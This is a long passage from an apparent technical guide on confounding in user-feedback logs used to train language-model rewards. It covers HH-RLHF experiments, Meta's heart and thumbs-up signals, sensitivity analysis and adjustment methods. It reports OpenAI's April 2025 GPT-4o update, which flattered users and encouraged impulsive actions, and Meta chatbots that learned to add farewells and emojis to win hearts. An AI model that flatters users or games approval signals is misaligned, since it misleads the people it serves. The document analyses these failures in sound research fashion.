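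Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much this matters using HH-RLHF, a public dataset of preference pairs from Anthropic. In one part of the dataset, the prompts are ordinary requests and labellers chose the more helpful reply. In the other, the prompts are meant to provoke harmful replies and labellers chose the less harmful one. Other researchers had added synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as the more helpful reply to a provocative prompt. With these labels, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary ρ, the share of training examples in which the type of prompt matched the labeller's objective. At ρ = 0.5 the two were unrelated, and at ρ = 1 they always matched, as in the original data.

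Every reward model was given the labeller's objective, so the confounder was not hidden. Yet at ρ = 1 all three designs scored just below 55% on mismatched examples, where guessing would give 50%. Their training data contained no judgements of how helpful a reply to a provocative prompt was. Accuracy on these examples improved as ρ fell. It was also higher in a model with a separate output for each objective, and higher still when training discouraged the model from encoding the objective in its internal representation of the text.

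Besides recording a confounder, a developer should therefore check overlap by counting how often each of its values occurs with each kind of text. In a real log, the user's objective is usually unknown. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking users to explain their choices or inferring their objectives from past behaviour, but did not test either idea.

### Hearts at the end of a chat

In Meta's well-documented experiment with heart emojis, the stage of a conversation influenced the learned reward. Han and colleagues observed that users generally used hearts to close a conversation. In their training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart.

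The reward model's input included up to ten turns of history, which partly indicated how far a chat had gone, but the model still gave high scores to misplaced farewells. In one published example, the user has only greeted the chatbot. The model scores a reply that says it was nice chatting and wishes the user a wonderful day above one that asks how the user is.

The randomised test compared three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on the heart score, and each answered at least a million prompts.

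| Weight on hearts | Replies containing "bye" | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72% | – | – |
| 0.1 | 2.0% | +9.7% | −4% |
| 0.3 | 2.8% | +28% | −16% |

Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without heart training. The 95% confidence interval for the largest gain in hearts runs from about 19% to 37%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats prompts as independent, but the test assigned versions by user, and each user may send many prompts.

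The test changed the whole model, so it cannot isolate the effect of "bye". The tone also changed, with more cheerful language and exclamation marks, and the largest gains were in role play, relationship support and companionship.

A rough calculation suggests that farewells contributed little. The share of replies with "bye" rose by about 2 percentage points. If each of those replies drew twice the usual number of hearts, and the farewell caused the whole difference, the total would rise by only about 2%, so other changes would account for most of the 28%. The farewells could have had a small positive effect, no effect or a negative one. Meta would have to add or remove them at random in otherwise similar replies to find out.

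Anyone adjusting for the end of a chat has to define it carefully, because a farewell from the chatbot may prompt the user to leave. Whether a reply was the last message can therefore depend on what the reply said, and comparing only last messages would remove part of the farewell's effect or introduce a new bias. It is safer to record whether the user said goodbye before the reply, because the reply cannot have changed that.

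Han and colleagues recognised the related difficulty that hearts come from separate conversations, so a reward model may not be able to distinguish a heart for the latest reply from a heart for something earlier. They tested this with Anthropic's helpfulness data, randomly keeping one reply from each pair and labelling it 1 if annotators had preferred it and 0 if not. A model trained on these single replies was only 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the pairs.

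This test shows that a model can learn from unpaired labels when the topic and the stage of the conversation don't confound them. Every prompt in the test had an equal chance of supplying a 1 or a 0, so neither factor could predict the label. In the real heart data both factors can predict it, so the result may not carry over.

Ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly on hearts, provide better evidence for the reward model. Across these versions, the average heart score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in randomised tests. The score was therefore a good guide to which of such versions users would reward, but it was less reliable for models trained to maximise it.

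Han and colleagues also used observational data to choose hearts as the training signal. They wanted a signal related to lasting satisfaction, so they ran a logistic regression of user retention on first-day reactions, counting users as retained if they were active between 8 and 14 days after first using the chatbot. A 10-point increase in a user's heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of retention, compared with 5% for thumbs-up, while the same increase in thumbs-down was associated with 7% lower odds. The regression controlled for several factors, including the number of first-day prompts and the use of image generation.

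Those controls may not capture why people came to the chatbot. Someone looking for companionship may leave more hearts and also be more likely to return, even if extra hearts do nothing to bring anyone back. Even if the whole association were causal, the effect would be small. About 0.1% of replies received a heart, so a 28% increase adds less than 0.03 percentage points. If the heart ratio means hearts per reply, that increase would raise the odds of retention by about 0.02%. Han and colleagues reported the randomised test in terms of hearts, so it is unclear whether the new versions brought more people back.

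### What went wrong with Meta's user signals

The team behind Meta's character chatbots considered several user signals, including hearts, thumbs-up and whether the user continued the chat within ten minutes. Nie and colleagues concluded that models trained to predict these signals were unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning, and gave four reasons.

Three of these fit the usual pattern of confounding:

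- **Ending bias.** Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common.
- **Uneven ratios across tasks.** The balance of positive and negative labels differs greatly between, for example, romantic role play and image generation. A model can predict the label by recognising the task without judging the reply.
- **Sentiment from earlier turns.** A user who was already pleased is likely to react well to the next message too, and the models relied too much on those earlier signs of satisfaction.

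The remaining problem, delayed feedback, needs a different remedy. Users often ignore an early clarifying question and react to the final answer, so the thumbs-up models favoured wordy replies over questions. But a good question may be the reason the final answer succeeded. In that case, the question's benefit comes too late to be credited to it in the log, and the developer needs to measure the outcome later. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) raises a similar concern that a user's comment may refer to an earlier reply rather than the latest one.

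Nie and colleagues also cite the failure of version V12 as a reason for caution. A preference model trained on user traffic favoured V12's replies 70.7% of the time, well above the 50–65% typical of successful versions. A similar model trained on internal conversations favoured them 43.7% of the time. In the live test, V12 raised engagement breadth, the average share of periods in which a user was active, by just 0.05%. Engagement depth, the average amount of activity among users who were active at all, fell by 2.9%.

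Averages over only active users can mislead even in a randomised test, because a better model may attract extra light users. This probably does not explain V12's failure, since breadth hardly changed. Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting and now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

However, V12 is weak evidence about confounding in user signals, because the 70.7% came from a model of annotators' preferences between replies, and the annotators were not the users who chose to chat or react.

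To catch superficial patterns, the team tracks features such as reply length, the number of emojis and the frequency of stock phrases like "I feel like...". It compares these features in preferred and rejected replies, and checks whether they increase after each stage of training. The team also filters out preference pairs whose replies differ too much in length or emoji count.

This monitoring can show that a feature is spreading, but it cannot show whether rewarding the feature is justified. Emoji use rose sharply in both V11 and V12, but engagement depth increased by 18.2% with V11 and fell with V12, so the emoji count alone would not have separated the success from the failure. Monitoring also misses any feature nobody thought to include.

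Hiding a feature from the reward model may not stop it from spreading. Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, yet the average number of emojis per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the writing model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Emojis may also have accompanied a cheerful tone, which the reward model could still detect.

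The team kept two user signals, continuing the chat and thumbs-up, but only as additional scores for best-of-N selection, in which it generates several replies to a prompt and picks the best as training examples. The main reward comes from annotators' preferences. This limits the influence of confounded signals but doesn't remove it, because they still affect which replies are used for training.

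### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

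A log could show a preference for flattering replies for two reasons. One is confounding. Users who are already happy may receive warmer replies and also give more thumbs-up, and friendly language may be more common at the end of successful chats. The other is that people reward flattery itself, in which case a flattering reply would get more approval even from the same user at the same point in the same conversation.

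Experiments provide good evidence that sycophantic replies have a real effect on people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, randomly assigned 1,604 people to sycophantic or non-sycophantic advice about personal conflicts. Some read a reply to a hypothetical dilemma, and others discussed a real conflict from their own lives. In both settings, people who received sycophantic replies rated them about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. They also became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

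More flattery does not always bring more approval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports two studies that randomly assigned people to one of four versions of the same model. The versions differed only in their instructions. One was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two were told to flatter to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. The two flattering versions did not score significantly better than the version without special instructions, which was already quite agreeable. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so the studies could have missed a modest gain.

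*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that ratings rose as replies moved from criticism to moderate validation, then fell when replies became openly sycophantic. But in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. These experiments suggest that disagreement lowers people's approval of a chatbot, while the benefit of extra flattery depends on how obvious it is.

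OpenAI's own tests also point towards a real effect. Before the launch, a small number of users tried the update in an A/B test and seemed to like it. According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, the winning version did well because users came back more often. These results probably would not have improved if the model had learned only features that accompanied approval without causing it. However, the test compared whole models that differed in several ways, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from flattery.

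Nie and colleagues link the GPT-4o episode to the ending bias they describe, in which farewells and thanks attract thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI's account does not mention the ends of conversations. Such confounding may have contributed, but OpenAI has not published the data needed to separate it from the real effect.

Perfect adjustment for mood, task and stage would remove the confounded part of the reward for flattery but leave the real part intact. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which is a problem with the outcome it chose. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded positively. The company has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a launch over behavioural problems even when the A/B results look good.

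## Testing for hidden confounding and bounding its size

A developer can know which factors might be hidden without knowing how much they distort a particular log. Several tests can expose the distortion, but no test on the log alone can rule it out.

### Two explanations for the same log

Suppose a news site's log holds 4,000 headlines, half of them phrased as questions. A story counts as a hit if it gets more than a set number of clicks. Of the 2,000 question headlines, 400 were hits (20%), compared with 200 of the other 2,000 (10%).

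In Model A, the editors chose the phrasing without regard to the story, and a question adds 10 points to the hit rate. In Model B, a question adds nothing. Editors simply prefer questions for big stories, which do better under any headline:

| | Question headlines | Hits | Other headlines | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big stories | 1,500 | 375 (25%) | 500 | 125 (25%) |
| Minor stories | 500 | 25 (5%) | 1,500 | 75 (5%) |
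| All | 2,000 | 400 (20%) | 2,000 | 200 (10%) |

The site did not record which stories were big, so it has only the bottom row. Both models fit that row exactly, no matter how large the log is. But if every headline became a question, the hit rate would be 20% under Model A and 15% under Model B.

This is why Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, call the assumption of no hidden confounding "fundamentally unverifiable". If we assume nothing about the outcomes missing from the log, we can learn very little from it. Anywhere from none to all of the 2,000 headlines that were not questions might have been hits as questions, so the hit rate if every headline were a question lies between 10% and 60%. By the same reasoning, the hit rate if no headline were a question lies between 5% and 55%. The effect of using questions could therefore be anything from −45 to +55 percentage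 points.

A useful test therefore has to draw on knowledge from outside the log, such as the fact that a headline cannot change yesterday's traffic.

### Tests that can expose confounding

The easiest test uses columns the developer already has. The developer estimates the effect without a recorded factor, then with it, and checks how much the estimate changes. On the rental platform, adding price changed the estimated effect of "affordable" from a gain of 10.5 points to a loss of 3. *Estimating returns to special education* (2021) applied this test to text by recomputing all its results without the texts psychologists had written about each student. It also examined whether those texts captured the psychologist's writing style or leaning towards a treatment instead of facts about the student. The same concern applies to using a language model's summary of a document as a stand-in for a confounder.

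If adjusting for more factors changes the estimate a lot, the raw comparison was confounded, provided none of the added factors is a mediator or a collider. Similar factors missing from the log may also bias the estimate. If the estimate barely changes, the added factors were not causing much bias, but missing ones still could be. Adding an irrelevant variable, such as each listing's ID number, would also leave the estimate unchanged. A stable estimate is therefore reassuring only when the added factors include good measures of the confounders the analyst most suspected.

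A negative-control outcome is one the treatment could not have affected. For a headline, it could be the site's traffic in the hour before publication. If the use of question headlines is correlated with that traffic, something other than the headline connects the two. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a valid control. The treatment must not cause it, and it must share the sources of bias that affect the real outcome.

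A control outcome can reveal a hidden factor only if that factor also affects the control outcome. To test whether farewells cause users to leave hearts, a developer might check whether a reply containing "bye" predicts hearts that the user had already left on earlier messages. The reply cannot have caused those hearts, so this check could detect confounding from users who give hearts freely. But it would miss the effect of the chat ending, which is the most important hidden factor in that log, because the earlier messages did not come at the end of the chat.

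When a control fails, meaning the treatment predicts it, the analyst knows that some bias is present but may not know which kind. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, point out that measurement error or selection on a collider can make a control fail just as confounding can. A pass is even weaker evidence, because two biases may cancel, the sample may be too small, or a small bias in the control may accompany a large one in the main estimate.

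A log from Model B can pass the control test even though its main estimate is badly biased. Question headlines are 50 percentage points more likely than others to be on a big story, and a big story raises the hit rate by 20 points, so the bias is 0.5 × 20 = 10 points. Suppose the control is whether traffic was above its median in the hour before publication, and big stories raise the chance of that by only 2 points. The control then differs between question headlines and others by only 0.5 × 2 = 1 point. With 4,000 headlines, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so a test at the usual 5% level would detect the problem only about one time in ten.

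Bots and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance what counts as a null result and which direction of bias they expect. But in a review they cite of 184 papers that used negative controls, 43.5% did not specify which type of bias the control was meant to detect, and only 4.3% explained why the control should share that bias.

The reverse test uses a negative-control treatment, a feature that could not have affected the outcome, except perhaps through the real treatment, but that arose in similar circumstances. Loghmani's "Happy Monday!" was one, because he added it after readers had voted. A newsroom could use headlines that editors drafted and rejected, which readers never saw. If, among stories with similar published headlines, those with a rejected question draft still do better, editors are reacting to something about the story that readers also care about. Finding no difference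 is again inconclusive, because the reasons for drafting a question may differ from the reasons for publishing one. Headlines that editors rewrote after seeing the clicks would be a bad control, because the clicks would have influenced the rewrites.

Developers with dozens of such controls can compare a feature's apparent effect with the spread of the controls' estimates. Suppose 40 features that readers never see have apparent effects averaging 1 point, with a standard deviation of 3. An apparent effect of 5 points for a visible feature is then only 1.3 standard deviations above the average, however small its ordinary standard error. Bots and colleagues warn that this calibration makes real effects harder to detect. It also works only if the controls are subject to the same range of biases as the feature of interest. To check for biases that hide real effects, Bots and colleagues suggest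 positive controls, which are treatments with a known effect that the analysis should recover.

The most expensive test compares the log with a slice of data in which treatment was randomly assigned. Kallus and Zhou give the example of hormone replacement therapy. An observational study found 40–50% less coronary heart disease among women who took the hormones, but a parallel trial had to stop early because heart disease was dangerously high among women assigned to take them. Many researchers suspected that women who chose the therapy also exercised more and ate better. Kallus and Zhou also cite an experiment at eBay, where search advertisements had looked effective because earlier analyses ignored how loyal users were and what they already intended to buy.

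The slice can be small if the suspected bias is large. The news site would need about 200 randomly assigned headlines of each kind to distinguish a 10-point effect from no effect four times out of five. Detecting a 1-point bias would take a hundred times as many. If the log and the slice disagree by more than chance would explain, either the log is biased or the slice covers different readers, stories or months. If they agree, that supports the log's estimate only for the treatment and audience in the slice, and only to within the slice's margin of error.

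### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

Since no test can rule out hidden confounding, analysts also ask how much of it would overturn a finding. This practice, called sensitivity analysis, goes back to the dispute over whether cigarettes cause lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and sceptics proposed that some unknown trait caused both smoking and the disease. In 1959, Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues argued in *Smoking and lung cancer* that the excess risk was too large for such a trait to explain.

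Their reasoning takes a few lines. Suppose smoking does nothing, and a hidden trait is present in a share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers. The risk is b without the trait and b + c with it. The apparent risk ratio is then

(b + c·p₁) / (b + c·p₀)

If b is zero, the ratio equals p₁/p₀. Any larger b adds the same amount to the top and bottom, which brings the ratio closer to 1. The trait must therefore be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. *Some history*, a chapter of online course notes, quotes the condition in its original form. *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) reports a risk ratio of about 60 for heavy smokers, and nobody could name a trait whose prevalence differed by nearly that much. Zwahlen adds that Cornfield and colleagues could not refute every objection. They won the argument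 by combining this bound with animal studies, trends over time and other evidence.

Cornfield's condition limits only the trait's link to smoking. Ding and VanderWeele later brought in its link to the disease as well. Let A be how many times more common the hidden factor is among treated units, and B the largest ratio by which it can raise the outcome. According to *A note on a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding*, confounding of this strength can inflate a risk ratio by at most

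A·B / (A + B − 1)

The E-value is the answer when both links are equally strong. Setting A = B = E and asking for an inflation equal to the observed ratio RR gives E² = RR·(2E − 1), and solving for E gives

E = RR + √( RR·(RR − 1) )

For a ratio below 1, the *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains, an analyst inverts it before applying the formula.

In Meta's heart data, messages containing "bye" were about twice as likely as average to receive a heart. A risk ratio of 2 gives an E-value of 2 + √2, or about 3.41. A hidden factor could explain the whole association if it was 3.41 times as common among messages with "bye" and made hearts 3.41 times as likely. If one of these ratios is lower, the other must be higher to explain the association.

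The end of a conversation could plausibly be such a factor, since users tended to leave hearts there. Suppose 80% of replies with "bye" come at the end of a chat, compared with 10% of other replies. If users leave hearts x times as often at the end, and "bye" itself has no effect, the ratio of heart rates is (0.8x + 0.2) / (0.1x + 0.9), which reaches 2 when x is about 2.7. These percentages are invented, but they show why the doubling is poor evidence that saying "bye" makes users leave hearts.

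We can check the method against a known answer in the rental log. Without the price column, "affordable" has a risk ratio of 25.8/15.3 = 1.69 and an E-value of 2.8. Cheap listings are 4.9 times as common among titles with the word as among titles without it, and price changes the booking rate by a factor of up to 3.5. Confounding of that strength could inflate a risk ratio by a factor of up to 2.3, which is more than enough to make a word that lowers bookings appear to raise them.

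### Objections to the E-value

The formula uses only the observed ratio, so an E-value contains no information about which confounders exist. Two logs with the same ratio get the same E-value even if one records every plausible confounder and the other records none. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accept that the number means little by itself and decline to give a universal cut-off. They recommend naming the suspected confounders and comparing the E-value with the associations of factors the study measured.

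They were replying to a survey by Blum and colleagues of how researchers use E-values. Of 87 articles, only 39% named a specific missing confounder, and 38% gave the E-value for the estimate but not for the confidence limit. The limit's E-value matters because an estimate can look robust even when its sign is uncertain. For "affordable", the lower 95% limit of the risk ratio is about 1.41, which has an E-value of 2.2, compared with 2.8 for the estimate. If the interval includes 1, the E-value for the limit is 1, meaning that no confounding is needed to explain the result. In at least a quarter of the studies where researchers dismissed confounding as unlikely to affect their results, the interval included 1.

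Researchers may also report E-values mainly when they are large. VanderWeele and Mathur agree that this probably happens, and want journals to require some form of sensitivity analysis in every observational study that makes causal claims. Of the 69 papers without E-values in Blum and colleagues' comparison group, 52 did not discuss unmeasured confounding.

Another weakness of the E-value matters more for training logs. VanderWeele and Mathur concede that when several important confounders are missing, even a large E-value is little evidence of causation, and the data probably cannot answer the question. A chatbot's log can easily lack the user's mood, expertise and reason for writing. A high E-value is then not a good reason to trust a finding, although a low one is still a good reason for doubt.

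### Bounds on odds and on variance

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum's method assumes a limit, Γ, on how strongly a hidden factor can influence the choice of treatment. Γ is the largest allowed ratio between the odds of treatment for two texts with identical recorded circumstances. At Γ = 1 their odds are equal and the choice is as good as random, while at Γ = 2 one text may have up to twice the odds of the other.

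Suppose the news site forms 100 pairs of similar stories, each with one question headline and exactly one hit, and the question headline is the hit in 65 of them. If questions have no effect and Γ is 1, either story in a pair is equally likely to be the hit, and the probability of 65 or more question hits is about 0.2%. For larger Γ, a hidden factor can raise the question headline's chance in each pair to Γ/(1 + Γ). At Γ = 1.3, that chance is 56.5%, and the probability of 65 or more question hits can reach about 5%. At Γ = 1.5, it can reach about 18%. The result is significant at the 5% level only if hidden factors shift the odds by less than about 30%.

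Kallus and Zhou use a related limit, the marginal sensitivity model. It compares a text's true odds of treatment with the odds predicted from the recorded factors, whereas Rosenbaum's model compares the odds of two texts, so the same Γ means different things in the two models. If price were missing from the rental log, Rosenbaum's model would need a Γ of 36 to allow for it, because the odds of using the word are 4 for a cheap listing and 1/9 for a luxury one. The marginal model would need a Γ of only 7.4.

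Cinelli and Hazlett measure the hidden factor's strength in shares of variance, which suits regression. Let R²_T be the share of the variation in the treatment that the hidden factor explains, and R²_Y the share of the outcome's variation that it explains once the treatment is accounted for. (Both are partial R² values, calculated after removing what the recorded factors explain.) The hidden factor can reduce the estimate to zero or reverse it if

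R²_Y · R²_T / (1 − R²_T) ≥ f²

where f² is the variation in the outcome that the treatment explains, divided by what it leaves unexplained. The robustness value is the strength at which a factor with R²_T = R²_Y would just reach this threshold.

In the rental log without prices, f² is 0.0174 and the robustness value is 12.3%. Price explains only 2.8% of the remaining variation in bookings, but it explains 49% of the variation in the word. The left-hand side of the condition is therefore 0.0275, which exceeds f², and the estimate changes sign. The robustness value is a convenient summary, but an analyst should check suspected factors against the full condition, even if no single factor seems likely to explain 12% of whether a listing gets booked.

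Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, applied this approach to text, using the general bounds of Chernozhukov and colleagues. To estimate the effect of one feature, an analyst has to summarise the rest of the text as a list of numbers, and any summary loses information. The resulting error is at most

σ · ν · C_Y · C_D

The analyst estimates σ and ν from the data, but has to choose C_Y and C_D. The value of σ is large when the summary predicts the outcome badly, and ν is large when texts with some summaries almost always or almost never have the feature. C_Y describes how much the lost information would add to predictions of the outcome, and C_D describes how much it would add to the weights that balance the two groups of texts.

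To find reasonable values, Lin and colleagues deliberately removed information and measured how much explanatory power was lost. They used Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs that a clinical trial had already compared. The lower bound on the effect stayed above zero when they removed categories such as exercise and healing from one of the better summaries, and when they masked the drug names, body weights and words such as "gain" and "loss". But the confidence interval included zero even before they allowed for lost information, so the posts alone did not establish which drug worked better. The method also assumes that the text contains all the confounders, so its bound accounts for what a summary leaves out but not for facts about the author that never appear in the post.

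### Training for the worst case

A developer can also use a bound to select a policy, which is a rule for choosing a treatment in each circumstance. A writing model is one example. Kallus and Zhou's method calculates how badly each candidate policy could do compared with a baseline, usually current practice, under any confounding up to a chosen Γ. It then picks the candidate whose worst case is best.

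The method starts from a standard way of estimating how a policy would have performed. Each record gets a weight of 1 divided by its propensity, the probability of the treatment it received, so that rarely chosen treatments are not underrepresented. If hidden factors may shift the odds by up to Γ, the true weight of a record with estimated weight w can lie anywhere between

1 + (w − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ·(w − 1)

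In the news site's log, every record has a weight of 2 because half the headlines were questions. Suppose the current practice uses no questions and the candidate policy uses only questions. At Γ = 1.5, the weights can range from 1.67 to 2.5. The worst case for the candidate gives the low weight to question headlines that were hits and the high weight to those that were not, which reduces their hit rate from 20% to 14.3%. Doing the opposite for the other headlines raises their hit rate from 10% to 14.3%. The candidate's worst-case gain is therefore zero at Γ = 1.5, and with any larger Γ the site should keep its current practice.

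Under Model B, the odds of a question headline were 3 to 1 for a big story, compared with 1 to 1 overall. An editor who allowed for Γ = 3 would correctly refuse to switch. If Model A were true, the site would miss a 10-point gain by refusing.

The worst case above is more cautious than it needs to be. Its weights for the question headlines average 2.33, but the true weights must average 2. If we also require the correct average, there is still a gain in the worst case until Γ reaches 2. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses the same limit on the odds and seeks the tightest bounds that limit allows.

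The comparison with a baseline is essential because a site that chose the policy with the best worst-case hit rate would switch to questions at any Γ. The same worst-case assumption lowers both rates, so 20% always stays ahead of 10%. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) notes that the two criteria choose the same policy when there is no hidden confounding.

Kallus and Zhou prove that if Γ is large enough and the baseline is among the candidates, the chosen policy will do no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the log grows. The KL penalty in ordinary preference training does not guarantee this.

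They tested the method on the hormone therapy data, learning policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluating them on 13,594 in the trial. The outcome was blood pressure, with an artificial bonus for treatment, which they varied across scenarios. When treatment was mostly harmful, the cautious method avoided the harm that standard methods caused but could not improve on treating nobody. With a moderate bonus, it found some women who benefited, while the standard methods still did harm. When treatment was good for almost everyone, the cautious method did worse than a standard one because it treated too few women.

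The result depends on Γ, which cannot be estimated from the data. Kallus and Zhou suggest dropping each recorded factor in turn and measuring how much the predicted odds of treatment change. In the hormone data, most factors changed the odds by a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, although age and a few others had larger effects. A policy trained with Γ = 1.14 stayed safe for confounding up to 1.2 and lost little if the confounding was weaker. One trained with Γ = 1.05 could do harm at 1.1. This benchmark assumes that the hidden factor is no stronger than the recorded ones. A rental platform that had lost its price column and benchmarked against minor details would choose a Γ far below the 7.4 it needed.

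Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) apply the same idea to language models in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*. They consider a model that performs well on one collection of texts and then has to work on another. The usual correction gives more weight to training texts that resemble the new ones. It fails if the collections also differ in ways that the model's representation of the text does not capture. They tested GPT-4.1 on competition mathematics problems and on altered versions of them. The corrected estimate overstated its performance, especially when the alterations changed the logic of a problem and not just its numbers.

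They then trained small models to minimise the worst-case error under an adjustable setting for the assumed strength of the omitted factors. A setting of zero gives the usual correction. On sentences rated for emotional tone, performance on the new texts improved as the setting rose to about 0.8 and then declined. On hate speech the best setting was about 0.06, so a developer who reused 0.8 would have been far too pessimistic. They found both settings by checking against labels from the new collection, which a developer may not have. For developers without such labels, they suggest estimating the setting by removing known information from the model's inputs, much as Kallus and Zhou do for Γ.

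## Adjusting for recorded factors

When a log records the confounders, an analyst can remove their influence instead of only bounding it. This requires unconfoundedness, overlap and consistency, and the controls must not include mediators or harmful colliders.

### Choosing the controls

An arrow diagram shows which factors to control for. The aim is to close every back-door path between the treatment and the outcome while leaving open the paths that carry the treatment's effect. Controlling for a factor closes any path that runs through it, unless the factor is a collider on that path. A path with a collider is already closed, and controlling for the collider opens it.

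An analyst can sometimes close a path without recording the confounder itself. Suppose a news site didn't record how important its editors thought each story was, but their judgment affected the headline's style only by determining which desk wrote it. Comparing headlines from the same desk then closes the path.

Cinelli and colleagues also consider factors that are not confounders. A factor that affects only the outcome, such as a public holiday that keeps readers away, is safe to control for and can make the estimate more precise. Controlling for a factor that affects only the treatment can make the estimate less precise and amplify the bias from a hidden confounder. Suppose a staff rota unrelated to the stories accounts for half the variation in headline style, and a hidden confounder accounts for the rest. Controlling for the rota leaves only the variation due to the confounder, which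 doubles the bias in a linear model. Analysts should also avoid controlling for consequences of the outcome. For example, they should not compare only stories that reached the "most read" list, because stories get onto that list by being clicked.

One factor can be both a confounder and a collider. *Adjustment Criteria in Causal Diagrams* (2012) gives the example of a study on whether low education raises the risk of diabetes, in which the mother's diabetes depends on family income and on her genes. Controlling for the mother's diabetes closes one biasing path but opens another, because it makes income and genetic risk correlate. Controlling for family income closes both paths.

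Few analysts know the whole causal diagram. One rule for those who don't, discussed in *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018), is to control for factors that precede the treatment and cause the treatment, the outcome or both. *Feature selection in stratification estimators of causal effects* (2022) advises against including factors that affect only the treatment. When the diagram is known, *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects* (Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins, 2012) provides a complete graphical test of whether adjusting for a given set of factors is valid.

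### Grouping, regression and weighting

In the earlier calculation, grouping the rental listings by price gave booking rates of 18% with the word "affordable" and 21% without it. As the number of factors grows, the groups soon become too small to compare. Ten yes-or-no factors define 1,024 groups, or about two listings per group in a log of 2,000, and many groups would contain only listings with the word or only listings without it.

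Outcome regression can adjust for more factors. The analyst fits a model that predicts bookings from the word and the price, then uses it to predict every listing's chance of a booking with and without the word. The analyst then averages each set of predictions. If the model lets the word's effect differ between price bands, the averages are again 18% with the word and 21% without it. A linear model with a single effect for both bands gives a loss of 2.7 percentage points instead of 3.

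Regression can hide a lack of overlap. If no luxury listing had used the word, the single-effect model would have applied the 2-point loss among cheap listings to luxury ones. It would have predicted a booking rate of 10% for luxury titles with the word, when the rate in the full table is 8%. Its output would not have shown that the data contained no such listings.

Inverse-propensity weighting models the choice of treatment instead of the outcome. As in the news site's log, each weight is 1 divided by the propensity:

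| Listings | Number | Propensity | Weight | Bookings | Weighted bookings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, with the word | 800 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 224 | 280 |
| Luxury, with the word | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 8 | 80 |
| Cheap, without it | 200 | 0.2 | 5 | 60 | 300 |
| Luxury, without it | 900 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 108 | 120 |

After weighting, each row stands for 1,000 listings, so the listings with and without the word have the same mix of prices. The booking rate is 18% (360 of 2,000) with the word and 21% (420 of 2,000) without it.

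The adjusted result depends heavily on a few records. Weighting counts the eight bookings for luxury listings with the word as 80, so two more would have raised the adjusted booking rate from 18% to 19%. The adjusted loss of 3 points has a standard error of about 2.3 points, compared with 1.8 for the raw gap. A log of 2,000 listings is therefore too small to rule out a slight benefit from the word.

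Analysts often cap large weights to make estimates steadier, but this can bring the confounding back. With a cap of 5, the luxury listings with the word would count as only 500 listings. The booking rate for all listings with the word would become 320 out of 1,500, or 21.3%, and the word's estimated effect would change from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 0.3.

A doubly robust estimate starts from the regression's predictions and uses the weights to correct their errors. The formula for the booking rate with the word is

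average of m(Z) + average of T · (Y − m(Z)) / e(Z)

where m(Z) is the predicted booking rate with the word at price Z, e(Z) is the propensity, and both averages run over all 2,000 listings. Suppose the model wrongly predicts 25% for every listing. Among titles with the word, it predicts 200 bookings for the cheap listings, which had 224, and 25 for the luxury ones, which had 8. The weighted errors are 24 × 1.25 = 30 and −17 × 10 = −170. They add up to −140, or −7% of 2,000, so the estimate is 25% − 7% = 18%.

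If the predictions are right but the analyst uses a propensity of 45% for every listing, the errors in each price band add up to zero and the estimate is again 18%. Only one of the two models therefore needs to be correct. If both are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 25.8%, the raw rate. It is also 25.8% when price is missing from the log, because neither model can use it. The formula can also help train a language model, but it cannot correct for a missing confounder there either.

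### Correcting the reward itself

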